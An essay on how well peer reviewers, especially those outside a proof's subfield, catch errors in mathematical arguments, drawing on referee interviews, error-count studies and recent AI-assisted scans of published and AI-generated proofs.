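# How Well Specialist Reviewers Catch Errors in Arguments Outside Their Field

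## What does it mean for a reviewer to catch an error outside their field?

In peer review, researchers read other researchers' new work and judge whether it is sound before a journal publishes it or anyone builds on it. Reviewers are specialists, and a long argument often uses methods from more fields than any one of them knows well. How well they catch errors in the parts they know less well depends on the reviewers themselves and on how journals, and lately AI companies, divide up the reading.

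Suppose a paper sets out to prove that every whole number above 100 has a certain property, and the proof has three parts. The first uses number theory, the study of whole numbers, to derive an estimate. The second uses that estimate in a probability argument to show that the property holds for every number above a million. The third is a computer search that checks the remaining numbers one at a time. A number theorist, a probabilist and a programmer each read the part they know and correctly find no error in it. But the estimate holds only for odd numbers, which the number theorist noticed and thought unremarkable, and the probability argument uses it for all numbers. All three reviewers approve the paper, even though it doesn't prove the claim for even numbers above a million.

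### Proofs and referees

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) describes a published proof as a rhetorical argument that one mathematician addresses to others. It draws on interviews with 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 people who work for their publishers, along with about 100 referee reports. Authors leave steps out on purpose, because a complete proof would be too long for anyone to take in. When they write "it is easy to see that", they rely on what readers in the area already share. The difficulty of working out an "obvious" step can vary with the author, from half an hour for Bochner to three months and genius for von Neumann, as the mathematician Boas joked. Proofs that list every step, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, exist mostly for proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof in a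 formal language.

The number theorist Granville (2023) argues in *Accepted Proofs* that a proof stands when it meets the standards of a community of trained readers, who ask "why?" a reasonable number of times and then rely on the published literature. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that a theorem earns belief only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that an unreadable machine product does not function as a proof at all. That last claim seems too strong, since a proof can establish its conclusion without teaching anybody anything. But Granville's milder view still matters for reviewing, because if authors cut steps to suit readers in their own area, an outsider has more missing steps to fill in than a specialist does.

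A referee is a reviewer whom a journal or conference asks to judge a paper before publication. At the most prestigious mathematics journals, editors first collect several "quick opinions" on whether the result is important, and only then ask someone, usually one person, to check whether it is correct. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average job at eight to ten hours, compared with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines, though some remembered spending fifty hours or even six weeks on a paper. The interviewees were relying on memory, and most were at highly ranked journals, so their accounts probably make refereeing look more thorough than it is. One editor thought that perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details of some papers. If a paper combines methods from several subfields, an editor may look for a referee from each.

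### Errors, gaps and fatal errors

An error is a step or statement that is false or does not follow, whether or not anyone can repair it. A gap is a step that the author omits or asserts without support. Some gaps are harmless because an expert can fill them, but others hide an error, and a reader often cannot tell which kind a gap is until someone tries to fill it.

The best-known case is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in 1993. One of the referees, Nick Katz, frequently emailed Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until he reached one he couldn't answer. That question led to the discovery of a fundamental flaw, which Katz had not noticed when he sat through Wiles's earlier lecture course on the same proof. Katz had first raised the problem as a question like all his others. According to Greiffenhagen, this is typical, as referees seldom point to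 a mistake that invalidates the result and much more often say that they cannot follow a step. Sometimes the difficulty lies with the referee. One wrote, on a second reading, that he was no longer sure why he had objected to the proof before.

A fatal error leaves the main claim unproved and has no routine repair. Most errors are not fatal. Granville reports that many referees tell the editor they need not see the corrected version, since they are sure the author can deal with the problems. In the early 2000s, Daniel Biss published papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* and other leading journals. The referees of the *Annals* paper let through a fatal error in Proposition 4.5, which invalidated the main result.

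Wiles's flaw was fatal by this definition because the repair was not routine. It required dramatic changes and a deeper understanding than the original argument had needed, although his overall plan survived. In 2003, Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a major advance on how close together prime numbers can lie, but it relied on a technical lemma that was true in low dimensions and false in high ones. Granville and his colleague Soundararajan discovered the error when they used the lemma to get a result close to the twin prime conjecture. The result seemed too good, and they traced it back to a counterexample. Goldston and Yildirim later found a correct version with János Pintz. A reviewer who had caught either error would have been right to call the claim unproved but wrong to call the approach hopeless. Judging whether the approach can be saved is much harder for an outsider than judging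 whether the claim is proved.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

The detection rate is the share of errors in an argument that a reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share they miss. A false alarm is a correct step that the reviewer reports as an error.

| Reviewer | False steps reported (of 5) | Correct steps reported (of 95) | Detection rate | Miss rate | Share of reports that are right |
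|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with care | 3 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Objects to every step | 5 | 95 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Approves every step | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | no reports |

A reviewer who objects to every step of an argument has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because the author still has to check every step. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the false alarm rate. This matters particularly for outsiders, because those who don't know a field's conventions may query steps that every specialist takes for granted, while those who feel out of their depth may let everything pass. Both are worse reviewers than a specialist, but an editor would have to treat them quite differently.

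To catch an error, a reviewer must also identify the actual flaw. A reviewer who rejects a flawed proof because of a mistaken objection to a sound step has reached the right verdict without detecting the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticize research on overseeing AI systems because most studies have asked only whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. They argue that a correct verdict gives much less confidence if nobody knows whether the judge found the actual flaw. They built five datasets of worked solutions in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked where it fails.

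All these rates depend on the total number of errors in a paper. For a real paper, such as a published proof, nobody knows that total, only how many errors have been found so far. Experimenters get around this by planting a known number of errors for reviewers to find.

### Three ways to be outside a field

A specialist is a reviewer who does research on the topic of the argument. An outsider is a trained researcher from another field or subfield, not a student or a member of the public. Even with that restriction, "outside the field" covers three different situations.

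The mildest sense of "outside their field" is another subfield of the same discipline. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the number could grow only barely faster than *n*, at a rate of *n*^(1+o(1)), where the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero. The model constructed sets of points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero (about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the version that mathematicians later wrote up). The problem belongs to geometry and combinatorics, but the solution uses algebraic number theory. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes a commentary by Timothy Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem himself. He writes that he lacks the background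 in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He also writes that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals* and the journal had wanted a quick opinion. An outsider of this kind can judge that a result is important while leaving somebody else to check that it is correct.

Some reviewers come from another discipline entirely, such as a biologist reading a proof or a mathematician reading a clinical trial. They lack knowledge of the field and may also bring the wrong habits. A referee in the laboratory sciences has to trust that the apparatus worked as the paper describes. A mathematics paper should in principle contain or cite everything a reader needs to verify it, so its referee should take much less on trust. Reviewers who move between the two therefore have to learn which claims to check, as well as what the symbols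 mean.

In the remaining case, as in the invented example, the reviewer is a specialist on one part of a mixed argument and an outsider on the rest. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI privately contacted a number of mathematicians to verify the unit distance proof. One of them, Daniel Litt, writes that OpenAI approached him because he had some familiarity with the number theory, particularly a construction of infinite towers of number fields. He had little experience with the unit distance problem itself. Choosing him was sensible, but nobody could rely on him alone to check the whole argument, and OpenAI did not. Nine mathematicians eventually wrote about the proof, simplifying and generalizing it, which is far more attention than a paper normally gets. Since the proof was correct, we can't tell from this episode how many errors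 such a group would have caught.

A panel is a group of reviewers whose findings are combined. A panel of specialists can cover every part of a mixed argument and still miss an interface error, which is an error in how one part uses a result from another. Each part looks right on its own. The estimate for odd numbers was an interface error. Granville lists one kind of interface error among the common sources of mistakes, in which an author quotes a result from another paper without noticing an assumption made several pages earlier.

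### Arguments written by AI systems

The unit distance proof was a single argument, and nine people read it closely. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 372 open problems across seventeen branches of mathematics, introducing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution and say that the cost of producing an argument has fallen to zero while the cost of checking one has not. Zero is an exaggeration, since Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing for each result. A referee's working day costs about as much, but unlike a referee, the model can be run in several hundred copies at once.

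At eight to ten hours each, reading all 722 manuscripts once would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. That is not much when spread across the whole profession, but qualified readers are scarce if only five people can follow every detail of some of these papers and those people are busy with other work. Three days after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) was still writing in *The Mathocalypse* of "if and when" the relevant mathematicians would understand all 372 results. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Leech and colleagues report that by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs, a proportion they consider normal for research at the frontier. Those errors were found in four days, and the total number of errors is unknown.

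Editors told Greiffenhagen that the author, who knows the substance of the paper far better than anybody else, is mainly responsible for its correctness. When a model has written the argument, there may be no such person, in which case the reviewers are the first people to vouch for it.

The problem is easiest to see in mathematics, but AI systems also write long arguments about whether software is secure or an experiment supports its conclusion, and people have to decide whether to act on them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge reliably on their own. Recchia and colleagues note that most of these methods, including debate between two AI systems, aim to help a judge find the errors in a solution. Often the hope is that a person who could never assess the whole argument can assess a small enough piece of it. Whether that works depends on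 who reviews which piece and whether anyone checks how the pieces fit together.

### Where the evidence comes from

A direct test would be to plant errors in research proofs, give the proofs to referees at different distances from the field, and count the errors each referee reports. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Some studies instead count errors that came to light after publication. These involve real papers and real referees, but they give only a lower limit on the number of errors missed, since a mistake in a paper that nobody studies may never be found. Other researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and sent them out for review. They know how many errors there were to find, but a planted error may be easier to see than one an author made without noticing. Still other studies compare experts working inside and outside their own field. These test the effect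 of a reviewer's distance from the subject, but seldom on anything that resembles a research proof.

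## What do referees of mathematics papers check?

Almost everything researchers know about refereeing in mathematics comes from asking editors and referees what they do, or from reading referees' reports. Nobody knew how many errors the papers in these studies contained, so the studies can't show what share of errors referees catch. But they give fairly good evidence about what referees check and what they take on trust.

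### What editors expect of a referee

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, surveyed 27 editors, nine each from what they took to be the top, middle and lower ranks of mathematics journals. Thirteen replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the editors rated the referee's tasks at 4.7 for judging novelty, 4.5 for checking correctness, 4.3 for judging interest and 3.5 for judging the writing. Of the eleven who said how much a referee should check in detail, six thought every proof and five thought some proofs were enough, although one of the six admitted to being happy with a referee who checks some.

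The editors, who rely on referees' reports to decide what to publish, also estimated what share of referees check correctness well. Their average answer was 52 percent. Editors of top journals said 61 percent and editors of middle-ranking journals 42.5 percent, but there were only four editors in each group. These figures are impressions of how conscientious referees are, not detection rates, and editors seldom learn what a referee missed.

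One editor told Geist and colleagues that referees need to check almost nothing if the results have already been worked through in a seminar or the author is well known, but insists on a full check when good results come from somebody less known. Another editor told Greiffenhagen that correctness is 100 percent the author's responsibility and 85 percent the referee's.

The reports that Greiffenhagen collected vary just as much. Some referees certify that everything is correct, while others write that they are comfortable with the overall structure but did not check every detail. Editors also complained of reports with remarks on only the first half of a paper. By the time such a report arrives, the journal has often had the paper for a long time, and one editor reported usually publishing it as it is, though grudgingly. Readers never see the report, so they cannot tell how thoroughly the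 referee checked the paper.

### Finding someone to read the proof

The referee has often published on closely related material and knows the editor personally, which helps the editor infer what the report leaves unsaid. But many editors don't know a submission's area well enough to know who its careful readers are. A topologist said that even among papers in or near topology, 95 percent were on subjects the editor was not really expert in.

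In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen (2023) uses the same interviews to explain how quick opinions help. Top journals adopted them in the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the number of senior mathematicians who could write full reports. One editor expects a senior expert to spend only one to five minutes on a quick opinion. The expert may also suggest people to check the proofs, often postdocs or recent PhDs the editor has never heard of. One editor said these junior referees write much more thorough reports, because an older mathematician who can see how to prove a lemma tends not to read the proof in the paper.

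Editors at some journals estimate that a paper with a positive quick opinion has an 80 to 90 percent chance of acceptance, while at other journals the estimate is below half. Greiffenhagen could not obtain statistics, so these figures are again impressions. If they are roughly right, most papers that a top journal rejects never reach anyone who checks the proofs, so a rejection from such a journal is very weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

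When no close specialist is free, editors have options besides dividing a mixed paper among referees from its subfields. They can wait. Authors in mathematics are used to this, and many think it improper to send a reminder within six months. If the quick opinion is strongly positive, editors can ask the author to name someone who has read the paper carefully. That would be odd in many disciplines, but some mathematics editors accept it because they regard correctness as close to an objective question. Editors can also make do with a sketchy report. Neither Geist and colleagues nor Greiffenhagen counted how often editors settle for a referee who works further from the topic, the number that matters most here.

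Conferences in theoretical computer science handle the problem more openly. Their papers also consist largely of theorems and proofs, but referees have only three or four weeks. Löwe, who has served on their program committees, reports that it is acceptable for a referee to write "I am not an expert in the area and didn't follow the proofs", so the committee knows that the referee has not checked them.

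A referee from outside the field can also check a paper carefully and be overruled. In 1953 the economics journal *Econometrica* was considering a paper by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, whose theorem became central to mathematical economics. As Geist and colleagues recount, an associate editor had chosen the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, relying on another referee's report of a few lines with four typographical corrections, and on comments from the associate editor, who had decided against checking the mathematics thoroughly himself. Economists soon accepted the theorem, so the decision turned out well.

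### Where referees look

Many of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed said they do not read a paper line by line. They first look for the overall structure of the argument, then spend most of their time on the steps they would not know how to carry out themselves. One opens a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier thought about the problem that the difficulty has to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

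Referees also look for warning signs, such as a result that seems too strong, methods that seem too weak to prove it, or a lemma that doesn't fit with what other papers have led them to expect. Another sign is a sudden drop in detail, which would make one interviewee want to check every word. Similarly, Greiffenhagen reports that the seven mathematicians Andersen interviewed compared results with what they already knew and typically checked in detail only those that looked surprising or suspicious.

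This is an efficient way to read, but nearly all of it depends on knowing the field. Someone who has never worked on the problem has no reason to open the paper at page 37 and may not notice that a lemma is too strong to be true. An outsider would have to read more of the paper in order, which takes far longer. But an outsider also has less reason to skip the parts that specialists find plausible, and an error that a specialist author missed is quite likely to be in one of those parts.

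People's accounts of how they read may not be accurate, however, so we should be careful about relying on referees' descriptions of their own reading. In a survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 92 percent of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock tested this in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018) by tracking the eyes of ten mathematicians as each read a research paper in their own field that they had been planning to read. They counted a reader as skimming if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the reading time, and none of the ten skimmed by this measure. The participants were reading to write a short summary, though, and a referee looking for errors may read differently. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that what mathematicians call a skim might be a session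 of up to an hour.

### Trusting the author and the journal

Most mathematicians read published proofs for ideas rather than to find out whether the proofs are correct. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine successful researchers, all of whom said that they read proofs for ideas they could use in their own work. Two of the nine volunteered that they do not check published proofs for correctness. Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe three ways of reading, based on these interviews and eight earlier ones. A mathematician may go through a proof line by line, break it into modules and concentrate on the main ideas, or accept it on the authority of others who have read it. Readers also test individual steps on well-chosen examples, which can expose a false step but cannot prove a general one.

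Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) followed this up with the survey of 118 mathematicians at top American departments that Inglis and Alcock later tested. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that 72 percent agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal published it, and 83 percent said that, when reading in a respected journal, they are often very confident of a proof because they trust its author. Respondents seem warier when they referee. Of 54 respondents with refereeing experience, 39 percent said that trust in the author often makes them very confident of a manuscript's proof, and 41 percent disagreed.

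Even 39 percent is a lot. If readers trust a paper because a referee approved it, and the referee approved it because of the author's name, then possibly nobody but the author has checked the proof. Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician from another interview study who describes how this happens. The referee of a long paper by somebody famous finds a claim plausible but isn't sure it is true, and wonders whether the doubt comes from not knowing enough. The referee is also short of time, and the author will take the blame for any mistake. An outsider will be in this position more often than a specialist.

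Experiments have found mixed evidence that an author's name affects how mathematicians judge an argument. Weber and colleagues describe one in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive they found an argument. Those who knew that it came from a book by the eminent analyst J. E. Littlewood rated it 17 points higher out of 100. But this argument was not a proof, and the effect vanished when the researchers used proofs, perhaps because the proofs were simple. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), nine mathematicians judged short proofs from an introductory course. Most accepted an abbreviated proof when they thought a colleague had written it and were more critical when they thought a student had. This difference partly reflects what teachers want students to show, so it is weaker evidence about refereeing.

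Trust in authors also has limits. Editors told Greiffenhagen that an author's reputation counts only in the areas where they earned it, and that referees may read more carefully when a known expert moves into another area of mathematics. Some authors are known for sloppy papers.

Mathematicians who have refereed also seem to trust journals less. *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs* (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) surveyed 243 researchers who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious German institute. The 191 who had refereed at least three times were much less willing than the seven who had never refereed to accept a theorem because a refereed journal had published it. With only seven people in the second group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. But full professors also relied on journals less than postdocs did. More than half of Mejia-Ramos and Weber's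 sample had never refereed, so the 72 percent figure probably overstates how far experienced mathematicians trust published proofs.

### When the referee isn't convinced

Referees more often report that they cannot follow a step than that it is false, so much of the later correspondence is about gaps. The author usually fills a gap with a more careful explanation, but sometimes this forces changes elsewhere in the paper that cause new problems. After two or three rounds a referee may lose patience, and one editor's rule was to reject a paper after three failed attempts. *Minor revisions* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) describes a referee who recommends rejection after the author has dealt with every point, including a logical gap, and the journal has called the remaining revisions minor. The essay calls peer review "slow, imperfect, and usually right", but nobody has counted how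 often it is right.

Some of these disputes are never resolved. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague checking a paper they did not believe, but they found no mistake. Another editor kept asking for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies. At a party, someone in the subfield explained that specialists doubted the result but had not found an error yet. Nobody had written this down, so an editor from outside the subfield had no other way to learn it.

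In such a dispute, the author has no false step to correct and the referee cannot show that the proof fails, so nobody can yet tell whether the referee has caught an error or raised a false alarm.

### Is one referee enough?

Editors usually ask for only one full report because checking a proof takes so long. One called a second report a waste of effort. This makes sense if correctness is an objective matter on which two competent referees would agree, and Geist and colleagues tried to measure how far referees do agree. Since mathematics journals rarely use two, they turned to one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science. They scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form is

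κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which two referees agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their version gave half credit when one referee said "accept" or "reject" and the other was in between.

Agreement between referees was 0.78 at the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at the computer science conferences. It averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. So referees seem to agree more in fields that rely on proofs. But they were agreeing on whether to accept a paper, which depends on its importance as well as its correctness. Two referees who both believe the plausible second half of a paper will also agree, and both will miss any error in it. Geist and colleagues call their overall answer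 on the reliability of the literature "somewhat ambiguous", which seems right.

Andersen argues that journals are justified in using one referee to assess whether a proof is valid, even though that referee doesn't read it line by line. Her case rests on general mathematical practice as well as on how referees work, which is important because Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*, thinks most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. In his account, somebody reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. A theorem also depends on every earlier theorem used in its proof, so he concludes that the literature is unreliable. Zeilberger (2008), in *If You Want Mathematical Truth, You Better Pay For It!*, agrees that most referees do not do a thorough job.

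Nathanson reports finding mistakes in his own reading but gives no count, so his account doesn't show how many published papers contain errors. He also says it is irrelevant whether he can fix the mistakes he finds, which seems too strict. Daniel Gorenstein found mistakes when he reread papers behind the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose proof is spread over many articles, but he could always repair them. That matters to anyone who relies on the classification.

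The usual reply to Nathanson is that mathematicians test a result by using it. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that mistakes are typically found when someone applies a theorem or tries to prove it another way, and that the person who finds the mistake is often the author. One interviewee withdrew a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after finding a serious mistake during proofreading that the referee had missed. On this view, refereeing only has to add "a bit of certainty", and later readers add the rest. Most editors think this small contribution is worthwhile, and some will not publish a paper that relies on a result no journal has accepted.

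This defense of the single referee is much weaker for a result that few people will use. As one interviewee said, if nobody studies the paper, the mistake may remain there. One referee's partial check is then the only outside check the proof gets. A neglected paper can still find a user years later. One editor's doctoral student was finishing a thesis when the editor saw that its main result could not be true. The student's computations were right, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. Some mathematicians say that an error nobody reads does no harm, and another day or two of checking would indeed be better spent on papers that matter.

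Use also tests a theorem less thoroughly than it might seem to, because many mathematicians apply published theorems without reading the proofs. They will notice an error only if it leads to something they recognize as false. Users from other fields are the least likely to recognize this, and they are also the most likely to need to rely on a theorem without checking its proof. Even when someone finds an error, the correction may not reach other readers. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, complains that some good journals do nothing about serious errors that readers report, or even obstruct corrections.

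## How many errors survive refereeing in mathematics?

Estimates of the share of mathematics papers that contain errors range from 1.5 percent to about half, largely because they count different kinds of error in different kinds of paper. Only a few of them cover papers that a referee had approved. Until recently, anyone counting errors in published mathematics had to rely on those that other mathematicians happened to find. Several newer estimates use AI models, which can look for errors in hundreds of papers at once.

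### Searching for counterexamples

In October 2026, Tim Gehrunger and four other researchers published a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. Gehrunger summarizes it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The researchers asked an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a server where mathematicians post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. The model then looked for explicit counterexamples to them. If a theorem says that every even number has some property, a counterexample is an even number without it. Each counterexample went through a verification step and received a severity grade.

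| Result for the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the literal statement fails but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: the error has a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors, meaning those that are close to fatal, appear in 39 papers in the first group and two in the second. If we instead count every false statement, repairable or not, the share of papers with errors in the first group rises from 6 percent to 64 percent. Most of those papers are probably fine for practical purposes. For example, a formula that fails for *n* = 0 is false as written, but it does little harm if the author was obviously thinking of positive numbers.

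The 6 percent is not the rate at which referees miss errors, because papers on arXiv need not have been refereed. Some of the 656 papers had presumably been through a journal already, while others were still waiting for a report or will never go to a journal. Referees may yet catch some of the 39 major errors. Even if every paper had passed refereeing, we would need to know how many errors the referees had caught in other papers to calculate a miss rate.

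The method also cannot detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, since a true theorem has no counterexamples. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, describes a preprint that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where certain functions equal zero. He found that the proof relied on a false lemma. If the hypothesis is true, as it may well be, a search for counterexamples to the paper's main theorem would have found none, even though the proof fails. Referees are supposed to catch errors like this one, and if mathematicians are better at guessing what is true than at proving it, faulty proofs of true theorems are more common than false theorems.

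Anyone who doubts a counterexample can work it out, which isn't true of a model's opinion that a proof looks wrong. False alarms are therefore less of a worry than with most other methods, and the 6 percent figure probably underestimates how many of these papers contain a serious error.

### Why did the rate fall?

Only two of the 137 later papers had major errors, whereas we would expect about eight at the earlier rate. Chance would produce two or fewer only once or twice in a hundred tries, so the fall is probably not just luck. The share of papers with no counterexample also rose from 36 to 61 percent.

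Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Authors acknowledged using AI in more than a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September, and many colleagues have told him privately that they run drafts through a model before posting them. The table fits this explanation quite well. Major errors fell by about three quarters, minor ones by about half and edge cases by about a fifth, as we would expect if authors fixed the serious problems first and left the pedantic ones alone.

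He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in such arguments. It's less clear why this would remove major errors faster than edge cases, so I give the first explanation more weight.

Referees will have fewer errors to find if authors are repairing them, but just as many, and less help in finding them, if models write errors that other models overlook. Even the first explanation makes the 1.5 percent hard to interpret, because authors who check their drafts with a model similar to the study's will remove the errors that the study's model can find and leave the ones that all such models miss. Comparing papers whose authors used AI only for checking with papers whose authors also used it for writing would help to separate the two explanations.

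### A much larger scan

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) tried a different method on far more papers. His system attempts its own proof of a paper's results, compares it with the paper's proof and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". Unlike a search for counterexamples, this can in principle detect a bad proof of a true theorem. The share of papers with errors ranged from 3.6 percent in geometric topology to 13.6 percent in a category for history and general articles. It was 6.1 percent in category theory, 9.6 percent in numerical analysis and 11.4 percent in dynamical systems.

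These numbers are much less reliable than their sample size suggests. Rivin gives the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, but the categories he lists add up to 48,996. He gives the error rate in category theory as both 0 and 6.1 percent, and discusses possible reasons for the zero. He also reports journal recommendations for about 13,200 papers in geometric topology, but says the system analyzed only 446 papers in that category.

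Rivin reports no false alarm rate, which is a more basic problem. A checker that wrongly flagged one sound paper in ten would report an error rate of about 10 percent even if no paper contained an error. This may matter here, because in category theory the model itself got 8.5 percent of the theorems wrong, more than the 6.1 percent of papers in which it detected errors. Rivin also lists seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but the verdict on four of them was "both wrong", and a fifth was judged only to be incomplete. A system's assessment of a proof is fairly weak evidence when the system has failed to prove the same result correctly.

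Some of the flags are clearly right. Rivin shows, for example, that writing out the first terms disproves a claim Euler made about infinite sums. But to estimate an error rate from the flags, specialists would have to check a random sample of them by hand, and also a sample of the papers the system passed.

### Published papers that specialists reread

Papers that a journal has accepted are better evidence about referees. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked all five himself and confirmed that the mistakes were real, and in some cases there was a counterexample to a stated theorem.

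If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 60, between 8 and 17 percent of the papers contained a mistake that their referees had missed or let pass. But Castillo-Ramirez didn't choose the papers at random. One was his own, from 2023, and he had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in its last section was entirely correct. The AI found an incorrect description of some of the functions in the proof of Theorem 17, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Selecting papers this way probably raises the rate, while the mistakes that the AI overlooked lower it. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many it overlooked.

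The most useful evidence about refereed papers comes from 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews articles already published in journals. Many reviewers only summarize the article, but Bergman read the papers carefully. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport counted the reviews that reported an error and found 28, exactly a third (*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, 2022). In 11 of these cases, or 13 percent of all 84, a result was wrong as well as its proof.

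Lamport counted only errors he considered serious and not easy to correct, so typos and most edge cases do not explain his figure of a third. But a wrong proof is easily confused with a wrong result. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologizes for having said in several talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

The papers all belong to Bergman's specialty, ring theory, and are not a random sample even of that, so the results should be treated with caution. Two of the incorrect theorems relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes, so the errors are not all independent. The distinction between a serious error and a slip also depends on Lamport's judgment of what the author believed. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, which he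 finds reassuring. But he says he settled one borderline case so as to match the earlier count, so the agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

Lamport knows of no reason to expect other fields to be very different. I think the figure of a third is too unreliable to apply to mathematics as a whole, but it is hard to dismiss for the papers Bergman read. If anything, it is too low for those papers, because Bergman may also have missed errors.

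The referees of those papers were presumably also specialists in algebra. If so, a specialist who read carefully found serious errors in a third of the papers that other specialists had approved. Referees may then miss many errors because of how they read or how long they spend, even when they know the field. Any comparison between specialists and outsiders has to account for differences in care and time, since an outsider who spends a week on a paper may catch more errors than a specialist who spends an afternoon.

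### Corrections that journals print

An older way to estimate the error rate is to count published corrections. *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) discusses a study by Joseph Grcar, who found that mathematics journals print significantly fewer corrections than journals in other fields. For comparison, *Errata in Medical Publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) found 4.2 errata reports per 100 articles in 20 medical journals.

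The blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes Grcar's conclusion that mathematicians probably have error rates no lower than other researchers' and that a culture of perfection discourages them from discussing mistakes. The blogger adds that they and a collaborator were still listing corrections to a paper ten years after it appeared.

Editors also contribute to the low count of printed corrections. According to Grcar, some journals privately advise authors to put corrections on their personal websites instead. Frans and Kosolosky describe a complaint by a mathematician named Hill, who sent a journal counterexamples to a paper it had published. The journal printed a correction that left out many of the flaws and, according to Hill, introduced a new error. More than two years later, Hill was still trying to publish the counterexamples.

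Printed corrections can also come very late. Brent admits that one of his own papers contained significant errors that nobody noticed for 21 years, although other authors cited it several times. The false lemma in the preprint on the Riemann hypothesis is adapted from a theorem that appeared in a refereed journal in 2016, an equation connecting the zeta function with the prime numbers. At *s* = 2, one side is about 1.216 and the other about 1.223. Anyone who had calculated both sides would have seen that the theorem was false, but Brent reported the error only in 2021, after the preprint reached him. Counts of known errors are therefore least complete for the newest papers.

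Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 book in which Maurice Lecat listed about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. We cannot tell whether that is a high rate without knowing how many papers Lecat looked through.

### Are half of all proofs wrong?

Mathematicians often repeat a remark that about half of published proofs are wrong. This is the most pessimistic figure, and it does not come from a count. Some credit the remark to Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, while other versions name nobody. In 1972 Philip Davis wrote that a past editor of the same publication had told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. A reader's comment on Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013) traces another version to a 1983 book on mathematics education. In that version, an unnamed past editor says that about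 half of the proofs were incomplete or contained errors, although the theorems were essentially true.

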